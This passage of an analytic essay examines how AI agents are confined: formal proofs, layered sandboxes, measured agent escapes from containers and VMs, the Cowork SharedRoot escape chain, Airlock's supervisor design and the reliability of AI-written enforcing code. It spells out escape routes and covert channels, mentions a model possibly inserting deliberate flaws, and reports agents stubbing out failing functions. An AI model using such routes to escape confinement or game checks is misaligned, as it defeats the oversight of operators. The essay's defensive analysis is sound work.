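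Servers also have many processor cores, but the proofs cover only a kernel running on one. The unverified multicore version lets only one core run kernel code at a time. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW reports that this can add around 50% overhead to important operations. He proposes running a separate copy of seL4 on each core instead, which is faster and keeps each copy close to the verified version. But each copy would need its own memory and devices, and something would have to divide these up correctly before any copy started.

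That job would fall to the boot code, which is unverified and a poor fit for servers. Daniel Schwyn of Neutrality, which is building a cloud platform on seL4, notes that the Arm version of the kernel gets its memory layout at compile time, whereas a server's firmware supplies the layout only at boot. He suggests moving these decisions out of the kernel into a separate program that runs first. This would simplify the kernel but add the separate program to the TCB.

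Finally, agents start and stop while the system runs, whereas the usual seL4 tools create a fixed set of components at startup, which is one reason people can check the policy. Zhu's experimental platform, Carrels, starts, stops and moves small applications at runtime, and he reports low overhead in preliminary tests. Some component has to hold the capabilities for creating and removing the others. Authority confinement would still limit that component to its own rights under the policy, but those rights would be very broad. The component would do the orchestrator's job, and the kernel's theorems would not guarantee that it used its rights properly.

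Neutrality is trying to close several of these gaps. The seL4 Foundation says that Neutrality's platform, Atoll, extends seL4's proofs to customers' workloads on commodity hardware and provides a mathematical proof that those workloads are isolated from one another. In December 2025, Amazon announced a comparable component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, which separates virtual machines on its Graviton5 servers and which Amazon describes as formally verified. Either product could be called "formally verified" even if its proof did not cover the binary, multiple cores, devices with direct memory access, or timing.

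## The view that independent layers protect more than proofs

The third view is that a company should spend less effort on perfecting one barrier and more on placing several different barriers around the agent. Most agents run on Linux, and nobody is likely to prove an operating system of that size correct soon. With several barriers, an attack has to get past all of them, so most attacks should fail. For example, an agent that broke out of a container would still be inside a virtual machine. If it broke out of that too, it would still hold no credentials and could reach the network only through a proxy on another computer.

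Some people who work on proofs agree with much of this. Martin Dehnel-Wild is chief scientist of Kry10, which builds an operating system on seL4. In the seL4 Foundation's summit abstracts, he describes security as an economic problem of making attacks so expensive that adversaries turn to other targets. He thinks this depends far more on wider adoption than on stronger proofs. In the same collection, Anjana Rajan of Atalanta points out that a system can be unpredictable even if each component behaves exactly as proven.

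The economic argument fits criminals better than agents. A burglar who finds one house well defended can try the next, but an agent trying to leave its sandbox has only that sandbox to attack. Attempts are also cheap. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of its test runs cost about a dollar each. Layers can't divert the agent to an easier target, so they have to make escape difficult.

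### What each kind of isolation leaves exposed

A container is a group of ordinary programs that the Linux kernel restricts to some of the machine's files, processes and networks. All containers on a machine share the host's kernel. A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is a program that handles most of the agent's system calls itself and makes a smaller set of calls to the host. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and few virtual devices. Amazon's Firecracker runs microVMs using KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that controls the processor's virtualisation features. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor and its firmware protect the guest's memory from the host.

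| Isolation | What stays in the TCB | What the agent can attack directly |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Host kernel and container runtime | Most of the host kernel's system calls |
| User-space kernel | Host kernel and user-space kernel | The user-space kernel, then the few host calls it makes |
| MicroVM | Host kernel, including KVM, and the program that runs the virtual machine | KVM, the virtual devices and the host code that handles the guest's traffic |
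| Confidential virtual machine | Processor and firmware, plus the host if it serves the guest's network and files | The firmware's interface and the virtual devices |

The first three leave the host kernel in the TCB but differ in how much of it an agent can send input to. Marchand and colleagues say large companies that run models typically use Firecracker or gVisor, while much open-source agent software relies on Docker containers. They cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a hypervisor as the minimum and to add containers inside the virtual machine to remove unneeded privileges.

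Counting barriers can give a false idea of how many an attacker has to break. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* lists six main isolation mechanisms for the virtual machine in its Cowork product. Only two of them would survive if the agent gained root access inside the machine. The guest's kernel enforces the other four, so one flaw in that kernel could remove them all. (Anthropic also reports that its hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp have been dependable, and that the part that failed was a proxy it had written itself.)

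### Escapes from containers and virtual machines

Marchand and colleagues, who work at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well agents break out of containers. It has 18 scenarios across three layers: four in orchestration, eight in the container runtime and six in the kernel. The researchers deliberately put a known flaw in each scenario. The agent gets a shell inside a container and has to read a file outside it. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so an agent that succeeds is still isolated from the real host.

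In the first results, from March 2026, the leading models usually escaped from misconfigured containers. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at scenarios of medium difficulty, and no model solved any of the harder ones. Soon afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, solved every scenario at least once in five attempts. Some of the improvement may come from its larger budget of 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, compared with 2.5 million in the first tests. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox stopped responding after the agent damaged it.

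The benchmark is good evidence that agents can exploit flaws that are present. It is weaker evidence of how often a well-maintained container has one, and it excludes escapes from virtual machines. The agents also found four routes that the researchers hadn't intended. Two of these relied on default login credentials in the virtual machine, so improving the container would not have closed them.

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes an August test in which the author asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from an ordinary virtual machine. The author counts three escapes, although the first only crashed the host. The agent exploited flaws in the host kernel, in the QEMU program that emulates the machine's devices, and in a library that provides its network connection. The host was easier to attack than a well-run server because it used an old Linux distribution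 and the author had turned off the protections against processor flaws. But the third escape also used three previously unknown flaws.

Extra barriers did help in this test. AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits which files a program can touch, blocked one route. The agent couldn't use another flaw because the virtual machine had no display. When the author ran the agent against Firecracker instead, it crashed the host through flaws in the Linux kernel but did not escape.

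Linux kernel flaws were unusually prominent in 2026. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* names Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia, and cites a count of 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities so far that year from Depthfirst, which sells AI security tools. The count overstates how many flaws attackers can use, because kernel developers assign an identifier to almost any bug fix that might affect security. Depthfirst concludes that containers are no longer a security boundary and recommends microVMs for untrusted programs. The article adds that one researcher has found four flaws in KVM, though KVM offers an attacker much less code to probe than the whole kernel.

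### PwnEscape

In October 2026, Paulos Yibelo of the company pwn.ai disclosed PwnEscape, a flaw that let code escape from a microVM. iTnews reports that the flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, which handles packets from guests, and not in Firecracker or KVM. Proving Firecracker and KVM correct would not have prevented the flaw, although a design like seL4's, which keeps networking out of the kernel, might have limited the damage.

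In the demonstration, Yibelo ran Firecracker in an unusual configuration, as root and without its "jailer", which normally removes most of Firecracker's privileges and restricts its access to files and system calls. Amazon said the flaw did not affect its cloud services. The demonstration therefore shows that one layer failed, but not whether the usual configuration would have stopped the attack.

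But the jailer is not fully independent of the layer that failed, because the same host kernel enforces the jailer's restrictions. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* reports that the researchers also changed selected parts of kernel memory in the lab, which might be enough to lift those restrictions. The jailer would protect much better against a flaw in Firecracker itself.

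### Airlock

In all these cases, the agent attacked software that it shared with its host. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), from Imperial College London and Microsoft, proposes a design that keeps the agent's limits in force even if the host is compromised. The system runs on Arm processors that support confidential virtual machines.

Airlock uses two of these machines. The workload machine contains the agent, its tools and their Linux kernel. The Airlock machine contains the credentials, the log and the supervisor, which checks the agent's requests against the user's policy. In many other designs, the supervisor runs on the host or in the agent's virtual machine, where an agent that takes over the kernel can also take over the supervisor.

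The processor and a layer of firmware called the Realm Management Monitor enforce the separation:

- The two machines cannot read each other's private memory, and the host cannot read either machine's.
- The workload machine shares one region of memory with the Airlock machine and none with the host.
- The machines notify each other through the firmware, so the host cannot forge a notification.
- Once the firmware has accepted the rules about who may communicate, neither the host nor the workload can change them. The Airlock machine can prove to outsiders, by attestation, which rules apply.

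The workload machine has no network card or disk that it can use by itself. It has one virtual device for network connections and one for files, and the Airlock machine serves both. A web request goes through these steps:

1. The agent tries to open a connection, and a small program beside it forwards the request to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request against the policy.
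3. The Airlock machine records the connection in an append-only ledger on Microsoft's servers and waits for a signed receipt.
4. The supervisor opens the connection through its own network card. The agent holds only fake credentials, which the supervisor replaces with real ones if the policy allows.

The Airlock machine also checks every file request, including those from the workload's own kernel. File requests don't wait for the ledger, which receives their records every two seconds.

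| What the attacker controls | What still holds | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| The workload machine, including its kernel | Network and file policies, credentials and the log | Every right that the policy gives to the workload |
| The workload machine and the host | The same protections for requests that go through the Airlock machine | The power to stop the system, and a route for leaking data |
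| The Airlock machine | Records already in the ledger | Control of the policy, the credentials and later records |

The leak in the second row matters for confinement because the workload machine still queries the host for the settings of its virtual devices. An agent could encode data in the content or timing of these queries, much as Lampson's service did with file locks. If the host had its own network connection, it could send the data anywhere. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge this channel and guarantee that an agent that reaches the network by such a route still won't have the user's credentials.

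They also exclude physical attacks, faults in the processor or firmware, and misuse of services that the policy allows. Files on disk need separate protection against a hostile host.

Abdollahi and colleagues aim for a small TCB, but theirs includes the Airlock machine's whole Linux kernel. By default, part of that kernel handles data directly from the workload. A flaw there could let the agent take over the Airlock machine, although the agent can look for one only through two narrow devices. The design added about 12,600 lines of code across the system, 629 of them in the firmware. The researchers used Claude models to help debug code and say they checked all of the models' output.

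Airlock needs Arm features that no commercial processor had when the paper was written. Its developers checked that it worked on an emulator and measured its speed on a development board that imitates the protection in software. On 12 agent tasks, the mean time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, and to 95.0 seconds with the ledger. Model calls took up most of that time, and local processing alone became 33% slower. These slowdowns seem acceptable for most work. The argument that Airlock is secure depends on its design, because nobody could attack the real hardware boundary. Like seL4's security theorems, Airlock does not yet cover the Intel and AMD processors in most servers.

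### What a shared flaw does to the numbers

Suppose two layers each fail with probability 0.01. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Now suppose that, with probability s, one shared flaw defeats every layer at once, and that otherwise each layer fails independently with probability q. To keep each layer's total failure probability at 0.01, q must satisfy s + (1 − s)q = 0.01. The probability that all n layers fail is then s + (1 − s)qⁿ.

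| Probability of a shared flaw, s | Both of two layers fail | All three layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |

When s is 0.001, only a tenth of each layer's failures come from the shared flaw, but two layers are 11 times as likely to fail together as they would be if their failures were independent. A third layer reduces the risk only from 0.0011 to 0.0010. The company would gain more by removing whatever the layers have in common, such as a host kernel.

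Nobody knows these probabilities for real sandboxes, and measuring them would be difficult. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. An agent also chooses its inputs and can try again when an attempt fails, so a layer that fails on one random input in a million may fail every time against an agent that has found that input.

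### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. It studied a method in which several teams write the same program separately and the system accepts the majority's answer. The method depends on the programs making different mistakes. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all of them on one million more.

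Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such tests if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, more than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot about 180 degrees.

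Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this application and said that the method might still be useful if its users allowed for shared errors. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment, and the pair responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

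Changing the agent system helped surprisingly little. Among pairs in which both programs had failed at least once, Ron and colleagues found that 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different systems.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very poor program accounts for more than half of the single-program failures, so much of the gain comes from outvoting it. In the worst groups, programs with the shared mistake formed the majority, which caused 419 failures.

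### When one model writes every layer

Neither experiment tested layers of a sandbox. A hypervisor and a web proxy do different jobs, so a mistake specific to one job has no obvious counterpart in the other. This is a good reason to expect their failures to be less correlated than those of 27 versions of one program.

In another respect, layers are weaker than voting. A majority vote gives a wrong answer only if several programs fail on the same input, but an agent can attack a hypervisor with one input and a proxy with another. It can therefore get through both layers if each has a flaw, even if the flaws are different.

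If one model writes every layer, the same kinds of mistake may appear in all of them. Several layers must read lengths and addresses from data the agent supplies, and a model that tends to omit a certain check could omit it in the hypervisor, the proxy and the sandbox runtime. An agent based on the same model might also find these mistakes more easily. Nobody has measured this for sandboxes, but the experiments on whole programs give reason to doubt that the risk is small.

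The results also suggest that using models from different companies only partly helps, since more than half of the pairs from different agent systems failed identically. Choosing layers that work in different ways may help more. If a proxy runs on a separate computer and the sandbox holds no credentials, a kernel flaw can do less damage, whoever wrote the kernel. Older components, like Wheeler's older compilers, may also help, because people wrote most of Linux and KVM before coding agents existed.

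### Whether faster repair favours defenders

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. Cybernews reports that an AI system from the company XBOW found a serious kernel flaw in code that human researchers had largely overlooked, and that a patch followed in July. The finder disclosed the flaw instead of exploiting it, and Cybernews knew of no confirmed attacks. Trail of Bits likewise reported the flaws that its agent had found in QEMU. Model use in the PwnEscape research cost under $700, according to iTnews.

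PwnEscape shows how long a fix can take to reach hosts. The kernel's developers accepted a fix on 8 October and merged it into the main version of Linux on 14 October. Debian and Amazon Linux then shipped it, but SUSE and Ubuntu were still working on theirs at the end of the month. Operators also had to restart each host, because no change inside a guest could fix the problem. Meanwhile, a security specialist at Perplexity said he had rediscovered the flaw with an AI assistant in under two hours, after seeing only a screenshot about the bounty.

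Other repairs were slower. A flaw that Depthfirst disclosed in August was still unfixed in Ubuntu's latest release when the company issued its warning about containers. One of the flaws in the Trail of Bits test already had a fix in the main version of Linux, but the author's distribution hadn't included it because nobody had recognised it as a security fix.

These cases are decent evidence that AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, but not that it gets patches onto servers faster. Slow patch delivery caused much of the delay. Letting agents install each fix as soon as the kernel's developers publish it would shorten that delay, but a single mistake or malicious update could then break every layer at once.

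## Whether enforcing code written by AI is less trustworthy than code written by people

How much an operator should worry about a bad fix from an agent depends on how agents' code compares with people's. Someone may distrust enforcing code written by AI because they think it has more defects, that its defects are more alike, or that a model might insert a flaw on purpose. These claims need different evidence, and any of them could be true without the others. None of them affects the argument from write access, which doesn't depend on how good the code is.

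### What a fair comparison needs

A study can show that AI-written code has more defects only by comparing it with human-written code that does similar work and has had similar review and time in use. Time in use matters a lot because agents' contributions to enforcing code are nearly all recent, while attackers have spent years probing the hypervisors and system-call filters around them. Anthropic's custom proxy failed where its standard components held up, but its engineers don't identify who wrote the proxy, and new code by people might have failed just as often.

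The choice of tasks can bias a comparison of AI-written and human-written code in either direction. Agents' code will look safer than it is if a company gives them only the easy changes, and less safe than it is if the company uses them mainly where nobody has time to review the result.

A defect rate per line can mislead too, because an operator is exposed to the total number of flaws. If agents made half as many mistakes per line as people but wrote three times as many lines, the total would be 1.5 times as high. Anthropic and Google have both published estimates of how much of their new code AI writes, but a company-wide share counts a line of a web page and a line of a sandbox equally, so it doesn't show how much enforcing code agents have written or how good that code is.

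Testing the claim that AI's defects are more alike than people's requires evidence about how often programs fail together. In Ron and colleagues' repeat of the Knight and Leveson experiment, coding agents' programs failed together 3.7 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, compared with about ten times for the students' programs in the original. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the groups differed in size and in how often single programs failed, but they don't support the claim.

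Similar mistakes matter most when a model also reviews the code, because it may miss the kinds of flaws it tends to write. The table uses invented numbers to show how large the effect could be.

| | Code by people | Code by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws per 1,000 changes | 20 | 10 |
| Share of flaws that the same model misses in review | 10% | 50% |
| Flaws left after review | 2 | 5 |

Here the model's code has half as many flaws as people's code before review, but two and a half times as many after review. A study that counted flaws only before review would wrongly favour the model.

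A model might also insert a flaw on purpose, and it could design the flaw to pass review. Counts of accidental defects are therefore a poor measure of that risk, which calls for tests of how the model behaves when it has the opportunity to insert a flaw.

### The Bun port

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript outside a web browser. In May 2026, copies of Claude translated it from Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, into Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the translation in detail. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he isn't a neutral source.

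The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner supervised about 64 copies of Claude at a time, and they finished the port in 11 days. It cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

For each file, one copy wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. In one case they caught code that had compiled without errors but released a piece of memory immediately after handing it to a library for later use.

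Sumner read a lot of the new code beside the old, but the port added more than a million lines, so he relied heavily on the reviewing copies and on Bun's tests. The tests make over a million checks, and he confirmed that they were running. When he asked the agents to get every part to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, and he had to correct this. In a sandbox, an empty stand-in for a permission check might let every request through.

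Sumner reports 19 known regressions, things that worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one, and says the team has fixed them all. That is a low rate, about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. However, he published the count eight weeks after merging the port, before the general release. Translators also start with a working program and its tests, which the author of a new sandbox would not have.

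Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, the expression inside an "assert" runs in every version of the program. The agents translated one of these into Rust's "debug_assert!", which the compiler removes from the version that users receive. The expression also did necessary work, which the users' version then skipped, while the developers' test version still ran correctly. If a sandbox's address check were inside such a statement, the sandbox would block forbidden connections in the test version but allow them in the users' version.

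Most of these mistakes had one cause, and they got past both the reviewing copies and the tests. This is what we would expect if a model shares its blind spots with its copies. But this mistake is easy to make when translating code line by line, and people might have made it too. Nobody ported Bun by hand at the same time, so we can't compare the two.

The programming language may have mattered more than whether a person or an AI wrote the code. In one regression, an agent had left a placeholder of 64 where the Zig code used 2,048, which caused large projects to reach an off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig version. Rust stopped the program, whereas the Zig builds for macOS and Linux would have written past the end of an array. Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes, partly because Rust releases memory automatically. About 4% of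 the Rust code is still in "unsafe" blocks, where the compiler relaxes some of its memory checks.

The port matters for confinement because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on it since version 2.1.181, released on 17 June. Willison (2026) found independent evidence of this in his copy, which contained the number of a Bun version that had not yet been released. Anthropic says that a privileged Claude Code process outside the sandbox determines whether to enforce the sandbox for each command. That process presumably also runs on Bun. If so, code that agents wrote is already in the TCB for confining other agents, although the operating system does the actual blocking.

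None of the regressions that Sumner describes in detail would have let an agent escape confinement. He reports 11 rounds of security review by an Anthropic tool and says the team addressed the findings, but he doesn't say how many there were or how serious they were. The port is good evidence that agents can produce a large, working runtime quickly, but much weaker evidence about security flaws, which ordinary users rarely notice.

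### The Linux kernel's rules for AI-assisted patches

Linux enforces the limits on most agents, and anyone can read its history, so it should be a good place to compare AI and human authors. Its developers accept code written with AI, but the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires a person to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the patch. That person must also add the "Signed-off-by" line, with which contributors certify that they have the right to submit a patch, because an AI agent may not add it.

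An assistant that looks for bugs must also try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, write a fix, test it and state what it could not test. It must never send anything to the kernel's developers itself. These rules require a person between the agent and the kernel, but that helps only if the person reads the patch carefully.

Models now also help review code. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reports that the kernel developer Jakub Kicinski secured a budget for reviewing patches with Meta's models. He said that several leading models check each patch, to filter out false problems reported by a single model. Using several models should also reduce the risk in the table above, if they miss different problems.

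From early 2026, the rules also called for an "Assisted-by" line on patches written with AI. At first the line named the tool and the model version, so researchers could in principle have compared the defects later found in patches from different models. In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* replaced these details with the word "LLM". Brauner argued that the names gave proprietary software companies free advertising and added little useful information.

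In October, about 30 leading kernel developers met in Prague and agreed to drop the line altogether. The news site LWN had found it on only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the 7.3 development cycle, about 10%, according to Linuxstans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains*. The real share of AI-assisted changes was probably much higher. One maintainer, Dave Airlie, guessed that about 90% of contributors now use language models. Some contributors hadn't read the rule, and others kept quiet for fear of a backlash.

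Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected that the project still needed a way to set expectations about AI. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, replied that contributors should understand their code, whatever tools they use. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, had wanted to keep the line but changed his mind. The September version of the Linux kernel documentation still included the requirement, but it was gone by early November.

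Torvalds's position is reasonable as a rule for accepting patches, since dishonest contributors would leave the line out anyway. But it ends one of the few public records of which enforcing code AI helped write.

Researchers can still use the record from those months, because a kernel fix usually carries a "Fixes" line that names the change that introduced the bug. They could trace each fix back and see whether faulty changes carried the "Assisted-by" line more often than others. The difficulty is that the unmarked changes were not all by people. Suppose AI helped with 60% of changes but contributors marked only 10%, and that AI-assisted changes had twice as many defects as the rest. Five in nine of the unmarked changes would then be AI-assisted, and as a group they would have

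(5/9 × 2) + (4/9 × 1) ≈ 1.56

times the defect rate of unassisted changes. The marked changes would have 2 times that rate, so they would look only 29% worse than the unmarked ones, when AI assistance had in fact doubled the rate. Honest contributors may also be more careful, which could hide the difference completely.

NetBSD, another free operating system, has banned AI-written code since 2024, according to iXBT's *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026). But a lower count of known flaws in NetBSD would not show that its code was better, because far fewer people use it or search it for flaws. The ban also depends on contributors' honesty, as the "Assisted-by" line did.

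### Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork is the closest public case to the question, because agents wrote much of a product that confines agents. It lets Claude do office work on a user's files, and on a Mac it originally ran the agent's commands in a Linux virtual machine. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that Claude Code wrote "pretty much" all of Cowork. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code* reports that Felix Rieseberg, the product manager, said the work took about a week and a half. The team already had prototypes and could build on Claude Code. According to the article, Rieseberg was probably referring mainly to the front end, the part users see.

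On 23 July 2026 the security company Accomplish AI disclosed SharedRoot, a way for an agent to escape Cowork's virtual machine. The Hacker News reports that the researchers connected one folder to a new session and sent the agent a short message. The agent then read and wrote files all over the Mac without asking for permission. According to Accomplish AI, the flaw affected about 500,000 people who ran Cowork on their own Macs.

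The escape had three steps:

1. The agent started as an ordinary user of the virtual machine. It created a private network environment, in which Linux allowed it to configure networking as an administrator could.
2. This gave it access to act_pedit, a part of the guest kernel that edits network packets. A recently disclosed flaw there let it gain root access to the virtual machine.
3. Cowork had attached the Mac's entire file system to the virtual machine, where only root could see it. The agent could now read or change anything that the Mac's user could, including keys and cloud credentials.

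The agent needed both weaknesses, which were of very different kinds.

| | Sharing of the Mac's file system | Flaw in the guest kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Where it was | Cowork's own setup | Linux |
| Kind of fault | The design granted far too much | A bug in otherwise useful code |
| Effect without the other | Ordinary users of the virtual machine could not reach the shared files | The agent would control the virtual machine but not the rest of the Mac |
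| Remedy | Share only the connected folders, or make the rest read-only | Repair the kernel, and stop ordinary users from reaching that part of it |

Cowork's sharing of files outside the connected folders is harder to excuse. Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI argues that similar flaws regularly appear in this part of Linux, so fixing one leaves Cowork exposed to the next. If Cowork had shared only the connected folders, no flaw in the guest kernel could have exposed the other files by this route.

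Anthropic had described Cowork's virtual machine as mounting the user's workspace and a settings folder, and exposing nothing else on the host. The two accounts could both be true if Anthropic was describing what the agent's ordinary user account could see. But then the limit would depend on the guest kernel, which the agent can attack directly.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no fix. Techzine reports that the latest version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default, so most users would no longer be exposed. People who run it on their own machines have to take extra precautions.

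The public record doesn't support citing SharedRoot as a failure of AI-written code. Nobody has published who decided to share the whole file system, or who wrote the code that did it. That code may not belong to the part Rieseberg had in mind, and a person may have made the decision and left a model to implement it. An engineer in a hurry could easily have made the same choice. The kernel flaw is in act_pedit, which is much older than coding agents, but a later change could have introduced the bug, and the published accounts don't identify who introduced it.

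Researchers have also reported two other weaknesses in Cowork:

- Rapid7 (2026) lists a flaw in the Mac version, which did not check whether someone had altered the virtual machine's disk image before starting it. Anthropic has fixed this.
- SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes a way to run commands as root inside the Windows version's sandbox and remove its network restrictions. Anthropic did not accept this as a security issue, because an attacker would already have to be running code on the user's computer.

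The missing check on the disk image was in Cowork's own code, so if Cherny's description covers that part, a model probably wrote it. But people also leave out such checks, and a few flaws in one product can't establish an error rate. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let it act on files in a folder before the user had said whether to trust the folder. These look like the same mistake repeated in several places, one that both people and models can make.

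### Old flaws in code that people wrote

People's code is not reliable, which weakens the case against AI-written code. iXBT reports that AI tools are finding real vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, including some in drivers that nobody had touched for 20 years. People certainly introduced those flaws. According to Phoronix's *AI Use In The Linux Kernel, Microsoft Defender On Linux* (2026), Torvalds used AI in October to make some patches easier to understand, and it found more long-standing bugs. He had already used Claude Code to draft a substantial improvement to the kernel.

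AI also supplies many of the repairs. In November, Torvalds said AI fixes had driven much of an update to the coming 7.4 kernel. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that AI fixes had begun to outnumber AI bug reports in the part of the kernel that runs BPF programs. Torvalds thought most other parts hadn't reached that point. Web browsers also have to confine code from strangers, and the same article reports that Firefox fixed 423 security bugs in one April release and Chrome fixed 1,072 bugs in June.

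This evidence weakens any assumption that code is safe because people wrote it. It doesn't show that AI-written code is safer, because the old code has had decades to accumulate flaws and most searches have targeted it. The same search of newer AI-written code might find as many flaws per line, or more.

Finding flaws is also different from avoiding them. In the Bun port, some copies of Claude caught errors that other copies had just made. An operator who asks a model for a sandbox and uses the first draft may therefore get worse code than the model could have produced with a separate review. The kernel's rules are based on the assumption that an assistant able to find a bug can nearly always fix it. That is plausible for a known bug, but it doesn't show that the assistant would have avoided the bug when writing the code.

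An operator choosing between a new sandbox written by agents and an old one written by people should probably still prefer the old one, because it has survived more attacks. If both are new, the operator can judge them better by what language they are written in, how well they were reviewed and how much access they grant than by who wrote them.

### A trial that would settle it

The clearest test would be a randomised trial on real enforcing code, such as a hypervisor, a sandbox runtime and the kernel code that separates programs. It would work as follows:

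1. Maintainers list the changes they need and assign each one at random to people working without AI or to agents. This prevents either group from getting the easier work.
2. The build system records the author, the model version and the reviewers automatically, so the record doesn't depend on anyone's honesty.
3. Some changes from each group go to human reviewers, some to the model that wrote the agents' code, and some to a model from another company.
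4. After the changes go into use, outside testers who don't know the authors spend equal effort attacking both groups' code. They use human auditors, fuzzing and several companies' models.
5. The researchers count the flaws that would let an agent exceed its limits, and compare how many flaws each kind of reviewer missed.

The counts in step 5 would test whether AI's code has more serious defects than people's code. The comparison of reviewers would test whether a model overlooks the kinds of mistakes it makes.

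Such a trial would have to be large, because serious flaws are rare. Let p be the share of people's changes that contain a serious flaw and q the share of agents' changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

changes. If p is 1% and q is 2%, n is about 2,300. If the shares are 0.1% and 0.2%, n is about 23,500, and the two groups together would need roughly two and a half times as many changes as a whole Linux development cycle. One company's sandbox would never have enough, so several companies would have to pool their records. The models would also change before the trial ended, so the companies would need to keep recording and testing instead of running the trial once.

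A smaller experiment could start sooner. Researchers could write one specification for a short but critical component, such as the check on a connection's destination address, and collect 50 versions from experienced engineers and 50 from agents. The same testers would then attack all 100. This would measure how often each group's versions fail and how often two versions share a flaw, though it would leave out the long maintenance that real enforcing code needs.

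## Whether AI systems can keep proofs in step with changing code

A proof would make most of these comparisons unnecessary, because a proof checker applies the same rules whether an agent or a person wrote the code. But a proof applies only to the version of the code it describes. Companies change enforcing code to fix bugs, support new hardware and add features, and each time somebody has to repair the proof before the guarantee covers the new version. If an agent writes a change in ten minutes and an expert needs three weeks to repair the proof, the company has to delay the change or run unproved code. So the view that authorship doesn't matter depends in practice on whether AI systems can repair proofs about as fast as they change code.

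### Why small changes break proofs

Suppose an agent edits the monitor that holds a set of grants G and a cache C, moving the search of G into a separate helper function. The monitor behaves as before and the theorem is still true. But one step in the proof script replaces the monitor's check with its definition and simplifies the result, and this step now stops at the helper's name. Adding that name to the script fixes the proof.

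If the agent instead gives each grant an expiry time, the invariant C ⊆ G is no longer enough, because the grant for a cached request may have expired. Somebody has to find a stronger invariant and reprove every lemma that relied on the old one. If the agent's edit leaves revoked grants in the cache, the theorem is false and the proof can't be repaired. The checker rejects the old proof in all these cases, and the maintainer has to work out which one applies.

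*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tested whether valid Lean proofs about short programs still worked after the code was changed in ways certified to preserve its behaviour. The proofs often failed because they relied on details of how the code was written. Many of the structural failures needed only a one-word repair, so a broken proof is a poor measure of how much work a change causes.

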